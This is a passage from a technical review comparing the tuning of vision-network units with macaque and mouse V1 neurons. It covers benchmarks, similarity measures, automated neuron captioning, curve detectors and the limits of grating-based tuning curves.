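The field of view can also affect properties that need no conversion, such as orientation bandwidths and F1/F0 ratios, by changing which units enter the sample. The small gratings used to locate receptive fields have 3 cycles per degree, which is 0.054 cycles per pixel for a 4° field of view and 0.134 for a 10° field. A unit that responds only to fine stripes might therefore enter the sample at 10° but not at 4°.

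Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, tested how much the assumed field of view affects how well a network's layers predict recorded responses. They used VGG-19 and assumed a field of view of 6.4°. The fifth of its 16 convolutional layers predicted V1 best, and its receptive fields, about 0.68° wide, were roughly the size expected of the cells. When they rescaled the images to change the field of view to 9.55° or 4.25°, the best layer shifted towards the one whose receptive fields were now the right size. The fifth layer at the original scale still gave the best result overall, but the fourth layer came close at 9.55°, where its 14-pixel receptive field covers about 0.60° instead of 0.40°. The layer that best matches V1 therefore depends partly on the assumed scale.

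Training a network on an animal's own recordings leaves less freedom in choosing how many pixels represent a degree of visual angle. In the mouse models that Lima and colleagues trained, 80 pixels cover 120°, or 0.67 pixels per degree. At that scale, the units' typical preferred frequency of 0.126 cycles per pixel equals 0.084 cycles per degree, broadly in line with mouse V1. At the 28 pixels per degree of a macaque model with an 8° field of view, the same frequency would be 3.5 cycles per degree, 42 times as high.

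### Matching distributions without matching mechanisms

Comparing properties one at a time doesn't show whether they occur together in the same combinations as in the recorded cells. Suppose half the cells in a sample are sharply tuned and simple, and the other half are broadly tuned and complex. A layer with equal numbers of sharply tuned complex-like units and broadly tuned simple-like units could score perfectly on the distributions of both tuning width and F1/F0 ratio, although none of its units resembles any of the cells. The benchmark includes a few measures that combine two orientation statistics from the same cell, such as the ratio of circular variance to bandwidth, but it doesn't check most combinations.

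Even units that matched cells on every property could produce their responses through different mechanisms. Physiologists attribute much of the surround suppression in macaque V1 to connections within V1 and feedback from later areas. In the benchmark study, large gratings also suppressed responses in purely feedforward networks, which have neither kind of connection.

Pogoncheff and colleagues added components modelled on the visual system to ResNet-50, one at a time, and trained each version three times on 64 × 64 pixel images. The table shows the mean scores with standard deviations across the three runs.

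| Added component | Surround modulation | All seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 ± 0.009 | 0.805 ± 0.011 |
| Centre-surround filters | 0.773 ± 0.027 | 0.786 ± 0.018 |
| Separate weights at each position | 0.847 ± 0.083 | 0.799 ± 0.012 |
| Divisive normalization | 0.860 ± 0.070 | 0.815 ± 0.011 |
| Normalization by differently tuned channels | 0.852 ± 0.020 | 0.820 ± 0.009 |
| More units for the image centre | 0.664 ± 0.063 | 0.805 ± 0.021 |

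The centre-surround filters, which have a positive centre and a negative surround or the reverse, lowered the score, although the researchers expected them to raise it. Three other components raised it by similar amounts, though the spread between runs makes two of those gains uncertain. If normalization and separate weights both improve the match, the score can't show which of them V1 relies on. An average can also hide changes. In the last row, giving the image centre more units, as V1 does, left the overall score at 0.805 because better matches in response magnitude and some other groups of properties offset a worse match in surround modulation.

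Combinations of components did better, scoring up to 0.858 overall. Adversarial training of the four-component version lowered its property score from 0.852 to 0.829 but raised its score for predicting V1 responses from 0.357 to 0.430. A network can therefore get better at predicting the responses of V1 neurons while the tuning of its units becomes less like theirs.

### What deep models add to the prediction of V1 cells

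Cadena and colleagues asked whether the cells that deep models predict better have a particular kind of tuning. They showed two awake macaques 1,450 photographs and four artificial textures made from each, displaying each picture for 60 milliseconds. They analysed 166 cells with sufficiently reliable responses and scored each model by the share of explainable variance it predicted. Explainable variance excludes trial-to-trial noise.

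| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per cell, followed by a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| Gabor filters with simple and complex outputs | 45.6% |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| Fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

To measure tuning, Cadena and colleagues showed Gabor patches to the three-layer network and recorded its predicted response for each cell. The Gabor model's advantage over the single linear filter was larger for cells with sharp orientation tuning and for complex cells. The larger advantage for complex cells is expected, since a single linear filter can't describe them. The deep models' further gain over the Gabor model was unrelated to a cell's tuning width or to how strongly its response depended on phase. They infer that the deep models capture something common to most V1 cells, and suggest divisive normalization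 as one possibility.

The method detected a link between tuning and the Gabor model's advantage, which makes the absence of the other link more convincing. However, all the tuning curves came from a model that predicted only half of the explainable variance, and errors in the curves could hide a weak link. The sample also contained few strongly phase-dependent cells. The group's index is the amplitude of a cosine fitted to the phase curve, divided by the cosine's offset, which is essentially the F1/F0 ratio. Only 16% of the cells scored above 0.3, so at most 16% would pass the usual cut at 1 for simple cells. The result therefore provides little evidence about typical simple cells.

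Whether deep networks predict V1 responses better than Gabor filters depends on the filters and the data. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 cells to textures and noise. Hand-built filters with five scales and four orientations, again with simple and complex outputs, clearly beat all the trained networks. An AlexNet trained to classify photographs did only modestly better than one with random weights. In the Brain-Score developers' comparison, the Gabor model with macaque parameters also predicted V1 responses better than any network with standard training, although an adversarially trained network did better still. When they rebuilt the Gabor model from the 2019 study, many of the networks beat it, as in the original. The six-point gain in that study is therefore evidence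 only against the particular set of Gabor filters it used.

Training helps AlexNet only slightly, partly because the regression can combine many untuned units into a useful prediction. Yerxa and colleagues repeated the V1 analysis with the number of units used to predict each cell capped at values from 5 to 1,000. With few units, the trained networks predicted much better than the random one, and the random network narrowed the gap to the trained AlexNet only when it could use hundreds. Accurate prediction from a large mixture of units is therefore weak evidence that any of them is tuned like a cell.

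### Tuning in digital twins of mouse V1

A digital twin is a network trained to predict the activity of recorded neurons, so researchers can test stimuli on the model instead of the animal. Lima and colleagues trained twins with eight different visual encoders on recordings from three freely moving mice. They then froze each twin and trained a linear readout on the encoder's 108 outputs to classify gratings into eight orientation ranges. Chance accuracy was 0.125.

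| Encoder | Correlation with recorded responses | Orientation readout | Contrast detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | 0.527 | 0.776 ± 0.022 | 0.908 ± 0.020 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 ± 0.091 | 0.906 ± 0.024 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 ± 0.085 | 0.865 ± 0.033 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 ± 0.049 | 0.785 ± 0.083 |

The small network and SqueezeNet predicted the neurons almost equally well and were equally good at detecting a briefly flashed Gabor patch, but their orientation readouts differed by 0.162. The figures after ± are standard deviations across three training runs, so this gap is about three standard errors. That is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. AlexNet and RegNet also predicted the neurons almost equally well, but their orientation readouts differed by 0.196, which makes a chance result less likely. Encoders that predicted the neurons better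 still generally supported better orientation readouts (r = 0.79).

The twins' design makes such differences possible. The orientation readout uses the encoder's outputs directly, whereas the predictions for the neurons also depend on a recurrent layer and a separate set of weights for each neuron. Two encoders can therefore arrange the same information differently, and the later stages can compensate.

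The encoder units had a mean orientation selectivity index of about 0.30, which Lima's group considers broadly compatible with mouse V1. The comparison is loose because the group averaged over phase, which removes the linear part of the tuning. Twins whose encoder units reached half of their maximum response at a higher contrast tended to be better at detecting the Gabor patch (r = 0.83). Twins with more orientation-selective units tended to be better at judging the direction of moving dots (r = 0.64), although most twins were close to chance on that task. These correlations are tentative because they cover only eight designs.

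### Whether similar populations have similar tuning

Some studies compare whole populations without matching individual units to cells. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two sets of responses through their inner products. Put a layer's responses in a table $R$, with one row per image and one column per unit. Linear CKA then depends on the layer only through $RR^\top$. A rotation $Q$ that mixes the units leaves this product unchanged:

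$$(RQ)(RQ)^\top = RQQ^\top R^\top = RR^\top$$

A rotation that changes every unit's tuning curve therefore leaves CKA the same, as it does the similarity score that Mohan's group used.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show that training, and not just a mathematical rotation, can change how individual units are tuned while barely changing RSA or CKA. They trained 40 small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits, half of them with an extra objective that pushed hidden units to specialize in particular digits. The specialized networks had more sharply tuned units, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. By RSA, they were as similar to the ordinary networks (0.961) as the ordinary networks were to one another (0.958). CKA was 0.976 for both comparisons.

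In their recordings from mouse V1, a well-chosen 5% of the 630 neurons, about 32 cells, was also enough to bring the similarity to the full population close to its maximum. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5% was enough. A high score may therefore reflect a small part of a population and provide little information about how the other cells are tuned.

The digit experiment concerns tuning to categories rather than orientation, and it used shallow networks and only one way of changing them. Bertram and colleagues also note that the extra objective altered tuning and connections together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The similarity scores did fall when the change was large enough. RSA dropped to 0.90 when the extra objective was five times as strong, though many studies would still report that as close agreement.

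## What tuning curves show that top-activating images and captions miss

Similarity scores for a whole layer can stay the same while the tuning of every unit changes, so learning what one unit does requires examining that unit. The usual method is to caption its top-activating images, often with a program. These programs have improved a great deal since 2017, but most still work from the unit's strongest responses, and much of a tuning curve consists of weaker ones.

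### How programs write captions

Network Dissection (2017) was probably the first program to name the units of a vision network automatically. It uses photographs in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each concept on a fixed list. The program finds the region $A$ where a unit responds strongly and compares it with the region $C$ marked for a concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

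The concept with the largest overlap becomes the unit's label. The method can choose only from its list of concepts, and it discards all finer differences in response when it divides the map into "strong" and "not strong".

MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, writes free-form phrases instead. Its training data, according to *DeViL* (2023), are more than 50,000 human descriptions. Each describes the 15 images that activate a unit most, masked to leave only the regions where the unit responded. *CoSy* (2024) explains how the program chooses among possible descriptions. For a description $s$ and a set of masked images $M$, it looks for a high value of

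$$\log p(s\mid M) - \lambda \log p(s)$$

The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost any unit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no human labels, because it uses CLIP to match the top images against a large vocabulary. In Describe-and-Dissect, one model describes crops of the top images and a language model summarizes the descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) presents MAIA, in which a vision-language model forms a hypothesis about a unit, tests it on new or edited images, and revises it over several rounds. According to MAIA's project page, one-pass labels rest on a limited set of inputs, are often imprecise and don't establish causes. MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both on artificial units with known descriptions and on units from trained networks.

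Such experiments cost more. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid about $65 to have MAIA describe 100 units of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA affordable for a handful of features but impractical for the thousands in a sparse autoencoder.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the strongest recent systems for labeling units. It starts with ten candidate labels for a unit: the five ImageNet categories that activate it most and five random ones. A language model proposes a new concept based on the candidates and their scores. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's mean response to them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model adds a summary of the best three candidates, and the system selects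 the highest-scoring label.

On the CoSy benchmark, LINE's average AUC was 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the unit more than a control image does. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE scored 0.97 and three older methods scored between 0.85 and 0.88. But the AUC depends only on which image activates the unit more, not on how much more. Zaigrajew's group also correlated each unit's responses to images with how well the images matched its label, as measured with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. LINE's average correlation was only about 0.05. Some of the shortfall arises because SigLIP measures the match only roughly, but a label can have an almost perfect AUC and still predict very little about how strongly the unit responds to different images.

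Oikarinen's group tested labels over the full range of responses. Crowd workers marked which of 90 images per unit contained the labelled concept, and the group correlated their answers with the unit's outputs. The Linear Explanations method did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16, and MAIA and two others about 0.12. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to only about 4% of the variance, although errors by the crowd workers probably lowered all the scores. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only method fitted to all of a unit's responses and not just the strongest. LINE came out later and has not been compared directly with Linear Explanations.

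These tests used late layers. For early layers, the best evidence is a supplementary experiment in which LINE was the only one of four methods to keep an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer tested. The earliest layer was the first block of a ResNet, just after the initial convolution, so LINE's labels seem to identify roughly the right kind of image even there. But LINE's image generator is prompted for "a realistic photo" of the concept, with varied angles and lighting, so nothing controls the width or orientation of the stripes.

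### What the strongest images leave out

Suppose two units both respond best to vertical stripes at 0.1 cycles per pixel, and both get the caption "vertical stripes". One has a frequency bandwidth of 0.7 octaves and the other a bandwidth of 2 octaves. Both values are within the range that De Valois's group measured in macaques. If the tuning is Gaussian on a logarithmic frequency axis, a grating $d$ octaves from the best one gives

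$$\frac{r(d)}{r(0)} = 2^{-(2d/b)^2}$$

where $b$ is the bandwidth in octaves.

| Distance from best frequency | Cycles per pixel | 0.7-octave unit | 2-octave unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100% | 100% |
| ¼ octave | 0.119 | 70% | 96% |
| ½ octave | 0.141 | 24% | 84% |
| 1 octave | 0.200 | 0.35% | 50% |
| 1½ octaves | 0.283 | less than 0.001% | 21% |

One octave from the peak, the narrowly tuned unit is practically silent while the other still gives half its maximum.

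The top images for the narrow and broad units would look much the same. If we select only images that produce at least 95% of the peak response, the stripes repeat every 9.4 to 10.7 pixels for the narrow unit and every 8.3 to 12.1 pixels for the broad one. Photographs also vary in contrast and sharpness, which affect the response too, so few people would notice this difference in range or mention it in a caption.

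If horizontal stripes suppressed one unit and had no effect on another, the top-activating images would not show the difference, but the least activating images can help. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of image to describe cells in macaque visual cortex. It is probably the most relevant test of captions on stripe-tuned responses.

One study ran 1.2 million photographs through digital twins of 438 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells. For each cell, a language model condensed captions of the 15 most activating photographs into one description. It did the same for the 15 least activating if the cell had enough baseline activity to suppress. An image generator drew new pictures from each description. A description of what excites a cell passed if its best picture drove the twin's response above the 95th percentile of its responses to the photographs,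 while a description of what suppresses the cell had to bring the response below the 5th percentile.

| Area | Description of | Cells that passed | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | What excites the cell | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | What suppresses the cell | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V4 | What excites the cell | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | What suppresses the cell | 97.6% | 13.3% |

The 96.1% for V1 is less impressive than it looks because Lad and colleagues rotated, scaled and shifted each picture to find the version with the most extreme response before scoring it. Rotating a striped picture changes its orientation and scaling it changes its spatial frequency, so the search could supply the values that a tuning curve measures. Random photographs went through the same search and scored far worse, which is good evidence that the descriptions contain the right kind of pattern, but not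 that they contain the right orientation or stripe width. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often failed to specify a feature's position, scale and orientation.

The result for suppression may be weaker because too many different patterns suppress a V1 cell for a single description to cover. The models may also describe and draw fine differences in orientation and frequency too imprecisely. Testing the same twins with gratings would help separate these explanations, because it would show, without relying on language, which orientations and frequencies lower the response.

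Invariance is also hard to judge from top images. If the images vary in colour, the unit evidently responds to several colours, but if they are all green, either the unit requires green or most stripes of that width in the dataset may be blades of grass. The dataset's hues affect the colour index based on top patches in the same way. To find out which property matters, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed.

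### Curve detectors and drawn curves

Olah's group measured tuning curves for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which Gorton considers probably the best characterized units in that network. Ten units in layer mixed3b respond to curves, each at its own preferred orientation. Many of the photographs that most activate one of them, unit 379, show clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs could reasonably caption the unit "clocks".

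The group first looked at photographs from across the unit's response range. One member sorted more than 800 of them, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. Curves produced the strongest responses. Curves that were too flat or slightly misaligned produced weaker ones, and those turned more than 45° from the preferred orientation produced the most negative totals. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, and most of those responses were weak. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its output when weighted by response size. The group attributes much of the rest to curves too faint for the sorter to notice.

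The group next drew simple curves, varied their radius and orientation, and plotted each unit's response to every combination. Some drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, so clock faces and other objects aren't necessary for a strong response. The responses filled a triangular region of the plot because each unit responded to tighter curves over a wider range of orientations. A curve contains more orientations as it tightens, from one in a straight line to all of them in a full circle. The plots also had thin streaks, where a barely visible change in radius or orientation altered the response by several standard deviations. Such instability would be very hard to find in a collection of top images.

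Filling in the drawn shapes or changing their colours made little difference to the units' responses, which agreed with what the photographs had suggested about colour and lighting. The group also describes the units as largely indifferent to texture. To check whether any edge at the right orientation would activate a unit, the group drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated a unit when one line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding the corner raised the response further. "Curve detector" is therefore a fair name for these units, although straight edges still produced some response and the units' tuning for radius is broad.

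Radial plots make it possible to compare many units at once. Direction represents the curve's orientation, and distance from the centre represents the response. In the two layers before mixed3b, curve units had a weak second peak 180° from the first, which had disappeared in mixed3b. The plots also showed two wide ranges of orientation where none of the ten units responded strongly. Captions would be unlikely to reveal these gaps, since "curve" fits every unit.

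InceptionV1's double-curve detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, were already known to cover some of the gaps. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of mixed3b where curve detectors are concentrated and repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoder's features matched known units, and others responded to more of the missing orientations. The autoencoder had learned from the network's responses to photographs, so the drawn curves independently tested what its features do.

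Gorton's autoencoder also split one of the double-curve detectors into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both curves. The third could be a real feature or a failure of the method. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the number of active features. As the penalty rose, the maximum response of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features grew. This suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact, but the evidence comes from one unit.

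The same approach helped with a second-layer unit that Olah's group could not classify. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A grating sweep of the original unit would mix these responses, so a clean description sometimes requires measuring the separate features instead.

Gorton also sampled photographs across each feature's range of responses, dividing the range from zero to the maximum into ten equal intervals and picking examples at random from each. Unlike top-activating images alone, these examples show how the response weakens, but they don't show which differences between the photographs cause the change.

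### The case for photographs

Photographs have an advantage over sweeps because they require no guess about what a unit responds to. Olah's group had to suspect that curves mattered before it could draw them. A standard set of gratings would also be a poor way to discover features such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail beside coarse detail.

Tuning plots can also mislead. In the next layer, the radial plot of unit 406 looks like that of an upward-facing curve detector, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs explained the extra responses by showing that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Without the photographs, someone might have misunderstood the unit even after measuring its tuning very accurately.

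Photographs have also done well in experiments with people. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that strongly or weakly activate a channel of InceptionV1, then asked them which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The example images were photographs in one condition and synthesized images in another, made by a program that adjusted the pixels step by step to make the channel's response as high or as low as possible.

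People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesized images (chance was 50%). They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Photographs helped more than synthesized images in most of the layers tested, including those where the images show mainly stripes, colours and textures. Experts did no better than other participants. Showing weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones tended to improve performance, which fits with top images alone not showing inhibition.

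The difference may arise because the network processes synthesized images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that images synthesized for the last layer of InceptionV1 take very different paths from photographs through most of the network. It also proves that nobody can reliably predict a unit's responses from such images without further assumptions about the function the unit computes. Predictions from gratings also require assumptions, which have to be checked beyond the first layer.

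Follow-up experiments have made the 92% less impressive. The new photographs in the original test came from the two extremes of the response range, which made the choice as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine networks, and accuracy with photographs was around 80%. For two of the networks, they then replaced the extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples, and almost to chance with synthesized images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People had evidently learned to recognize the images at the top of a unit's response range, but had learned much less about the range just below, where the narrow and broad units in the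 worked example start to differ.

The study left out first convolutional layers because their filters can be inspected directly. It included other early layers, and for most networks depth made little difference to accuracy. But in the two networks trained on 400 million images with captions, early units were harder to predict than late ones.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether people can tell which part of an image activates a unit. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a different square covered, and judged which copy activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without example images and about 67% of the time with them, whether the examples were photographs or synthesized images. Top images therefore give people only a little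 information about which of several correlated features drives a unit.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the original choice task. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, which should tell people almost nothing. Participants were still right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer by recognizing what the unit does not respond to. ResNet-50 had the higher published score, 83% to the transformer's 80%, but the transformer scores higher relative to these baselines.

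Colin's group replaced the choice with two other tasks, in which people either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. Across six vision transformers, people's confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. They felt most certain about the features of DINOv2, which ranked last for locating features and second to last for how well descriptions matched the images. The experiment covered only the final layer of each network, so it doesn't show whether people are as overconfident about early-layer features such as stripes.

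These experiments show that photographs help people more than synthesized images do, but none of them gave people a tuning curve, so they don't show how either kind of image compares with one. A direct test on early layers would give one group of participants the top images, another the tuning curves and a third both, then ask all three to predict a unit's responses to photographs from across its whole response range.

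### Captions with measurements in them

The choice between photographs and sweeps depends on the question.

| Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| What kind of pattern activates the unit? | Top-activating photographs and a caption |
| How quickly does the response fall when one property changes? | A tuning curve for that property |
| What pushes the output below baseline? | A sweep read before rectification, plus the least activating photographs |
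| Does the unit need a particular colour, phase or position? | Stimuli that differ only in that property |
| Does a layer cover every orientation? | Tuning curves for all its units, plotted together |
| Does the unit respond to something nobody thought to test? | Photographs sampled from the whole response range |

A caption can carry the answers to several of these at once. Linear Explanations already attaches numbers to words, with descriptions such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat". For an early-layer unit, the numbers could be measured tuning parameters:

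Among full-contrast gratings, the unit responds most strongly to vertical stripes at 0.10 cycles per pixel, reaching 80% of its strongest response to a photograph. Its frequency bandwidth is 0.7 octaves and its orientation half-width is 25°. It resembles a simple cell, with an F1/F0 ratio of 1.5 after rectification. Horizontal stripes reduce its summed input below the value for grey.

The contrast has to be included because tuning width depends on it. The final percentage indicates how much of the unit's behaviour the other numbers describe. At 80%, gratings come close to what the unit responds to best, but at 20% the other numbers would describe only a minor part of its behaviour, and the photographs would be a better place to start.

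Adding these numbers would take little computation. Jang and Tong's sweep needed 1,500 pictures, and running them once gives the responses of every unit in a network, whereas MAIA's experiments cost roughly a dollar per unit. Captions with numbers are also easier to check. A program can draw the described grating exactly, with no image generator and no search over rotations and scales. It can then draw others an octave away or turned by 25° and compare the predicted responses with the real ones. The most important check is the one Oikarinen's group used, the correlation between predicted and real responses across ordinary photographs, which would show whether the added numbers improve on the words alone.

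## Where gratings and Gabor models fail to describe a unit

A caption that gives tuning numbers relies on three assumptions: that gratings drive the unit well, that the tuning parameters act independently, and that the tuning curve predicts the unit's responses to photographs. Before rectification, a first-layer unit's responses to gratings are enough to predict its response to any photograph. This isn't true of deeper units, so each assumption needs its own test.

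### How strongly gratings drive a unit

To check the drive, divide the unit's best response to a grating by the mean of its ten best responses to photographs:

$$D = \frac{\text{largest response to a grating}}{\text{mean of the ten largest responses to photographs}}$$

The sample caption in the previous section included a similar percentage, but based on the single best photograph. Averaging ten photographs prevents one odd picture from setting the scale. Subtracting the output for plain grey from both numbers also helps. For example, if a unit gives 5 for grey, 6 for the best grating and an average of 10 for the best photographs, the raw ratio is 0.6. Relative to grey, the grating adds 1 and the photographs add 5, so the corrected ratio is 0.2.

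Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a University of Washington thesis, used the uncorrected ratio with bars instead of gratings. The thesis examines the usual way physiologists find a neuron's receptive field, moving a bar around until the neuron responds. Fu showed 33,984 black and white bars to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. To map each unit's receptive field, Fu summed the bars that gave at least half of the maximum response, weighted by the response. Fu made a second map as the reference by tracing the unit's responses to its 100 best photograph patches back to the pixels that contributed to them. Covering parts of the patches with noise gave almost the same maps in AlexNet, so the reference seems reliable.

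Bars worked fairly well in AlexNet's second layer, where the horizontal positions of the two maps' centres correlated at 0.81. In deeper layers, both this correlation and the overlap between the maps fell. The true centres hardly vary in those layers, which alone would lower the correlation, but the fall in overlap suggests that the bar maps also got worse. VGG-16 showed a similar decline, while ResNet-18 was irregular, with the best overlap in its sixth convolutional layer. Fu left out the layers with the smallest receptive fields, including AlexNet's first, because many of the bars would have been too small to recognize.

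The likely cause of these failures is that bars drive the units less than photographs do. In AlexNet, a unit's strongest response to a bar was usually less than half its strongest response to a photograph, and never exceeded it. For many units, no bar produced a positive response. Colour explains some of the failures. One third-layer unit responds to a magenta spot near the centre of its receptive field, but the map from black and white bars put the spot on the wrong side. Coloured bars corrected the map but didn't change the overall decline with depth.

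The ratios probably exaggerate the difference between bars and photographs. Fu drew the bars with pixel values of −1 and 1, but scaled the photographs to a standard deviation of 1. With the usual ImageNet constants, this scaling puts white at 2.2 or more and black at about −2, so the photographs could have about 2.2 times the contrast of the bars. Rectification and max pooling preserve scale, so in a network without biases, bars with the same contrast as the photographs would have produced 2.2 times the response. This could raise a ratio of 0.45 to about 1. Lower contrast couldn't explain the units that gave no positive response to any bar, because in such a network changing the contrast never changes the sign of a response. The photographs also offered many more candidates than the bars, since AlexNet's second layer has a 27 × 27 grid and 50,000 photographs therefore contain about 36 million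 overlapping patches.

Pospisil and colleagues avoided the contrast problem by drawing their white shapes on the same brightness scale as the photographs. For the ten units in each layer that best matched their model of V4 neurons, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in layers two to four, and more than eight times the response in the last layer. Contrast therefore does not fully explain why shapes produce weaker responses relative to photographs in deeper layers, although 362 shapes are a small set to compare with 50,000 photographs.

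Fu also tried mapping with gratings, but large patches blurred the maps because often only part of a patch drove the unit. The thesis doesn't report the drive ratio for gratings, though it would be easy to calculate. *Artiphysiology Tool Box* (Fu, 2021), earlier code from the same lab, loads each unit's largest grating response and its bar ratio, and by default drops units with a bar ratio below 0.2.

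### When orientation and frequency depend on each other

A caption that gives one orientation half-width and one frequency bandwidth treats the response as a product, $r(\theta, f) = g(\theta)\,h(f)$. This isn't exactly true even of a Gabor filter. Take a round one, with equal envelope widths $\sigma$ and preferred frequency $f_0$. Its response to a grating of frequency $f$, turned by $\theta$ from the preferred orientation, is proportional to

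$$\exp\left(-2\pi^2\sigma^2\left[f^2 + f_0^2 - 2 f f_0\cos\theta\right]\right)$$

At a fixed frequency, this falls to half its peak at

$$\theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{4\pi^2\sigma^2 f f_0}\right)$$

The half-width therefore shrinks as the frequency rises. The table uses the same filter as the earlier bandwidth example, with $f_0 = 0.2$ cycles per pixel and $\sigma = 2.5$ pixels.

| Frequency, cycles per pixel | Response at the best orientation | Orientation half-width |
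|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 30.7° |
| 0.2 | 100% | 21.6° |
| 0.3 | 29% | 17.6° |

Turning a grating by 30.7° reduces the response to a quarter at 0.2 cycles per pixel, but only to half at 0.1 cycles per pixel. An orientation curve measured only at the higher frequency would therefore overestimate the drop at the lower one.

Testing for independence requires measuring the response to every combination of orientation and frequency and arranging the responses in a table. If the product rule holds, the singular value decomposition described earlier reproduces the table from a single orientation curve and a single frequency curve. A common measure of separability is the share of the total squared response that the product of these two curves accounts for, but a high share can hide differences in orientation tuning between frequencies. For the filter above, tested every 15° at the three frequencies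 in the table, the share is 99% even though the half-width at 0.1 is 1.7 times the half-width at 0.3, because the weak responses at those two frequencies contribute little to the total. It is better to report the preferred orientation and half-width separately for each frequency.

Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016), in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, found that neurons' orientation selectivity changed with the spatial frequency of the stimulus, and suggested that asymmetric Gabor-type receptive fields could explain this. The tuning width of ordinary Gabor filters also changes with frequency, so a changing width is only weak evidence against the Gabor model.

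*Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* compares two ways a cortical neuron could combine its inputs. If the inputs line up as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, the receptive field resembles a Gabor function and its preferred orientation is the same at every spatial frequency. Randomly connected inputs can also produce orientation tuning, but then the preferred orientation shifts with frequency. Comparing orientation curves across frequencies can therefore distinguish the two, while a single curve doesn't.

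*Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex* describes measuring the full table in mice by showing gratings with random orientations and frequencies, four per second for 20 minutes. Most of the network sweeps described earlier already include every combination of orientation and frequency, so only the analysis needs to change.

### Units that no single grating drives

Even a complete table of a unit's responses to single gratings can fail to show what the unit does. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\; a + b - 1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of detectors for vertical and horizontal stripes, and each output peaks at 1.

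| Stimulus | $a$ | $b$ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Vertical grating | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Horizontal grating | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both together (a plaid) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The unit responds to a combination of gratings but gives zero for each grating shown alone, so a sweep through single gratings would wrongly suggest that it doesn't respond to stripes.

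This depends on the two detectors' tuning curves having little overlap. If the curves are Gaussian with a half-width of 25° and the preferred orientations are less than about 32° apart, a grating oriented halfway between them can activate both detectors enough to pass the threshold. At a separation of 20°, for example, each detector responds to that grating at 0.895 and the unit responds at 0.29. The unit would then look like an ordinary detector for an orientation that neither of its inputs prefers.

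Each grating in a plaid can have only half the full contrast, because two full-contrast gratings add up to values beyond black and white. If the detectors' outputs are proportional to contrast, each detector then outputs 0.5 and the unit doesn't respond to the plaid either. The example works if the detectors already reach their peak output at half contrast. It also works if they cover different parts of the receptive field, in which case the effective stimulus is a corner, whose two sides can both have full contrast.

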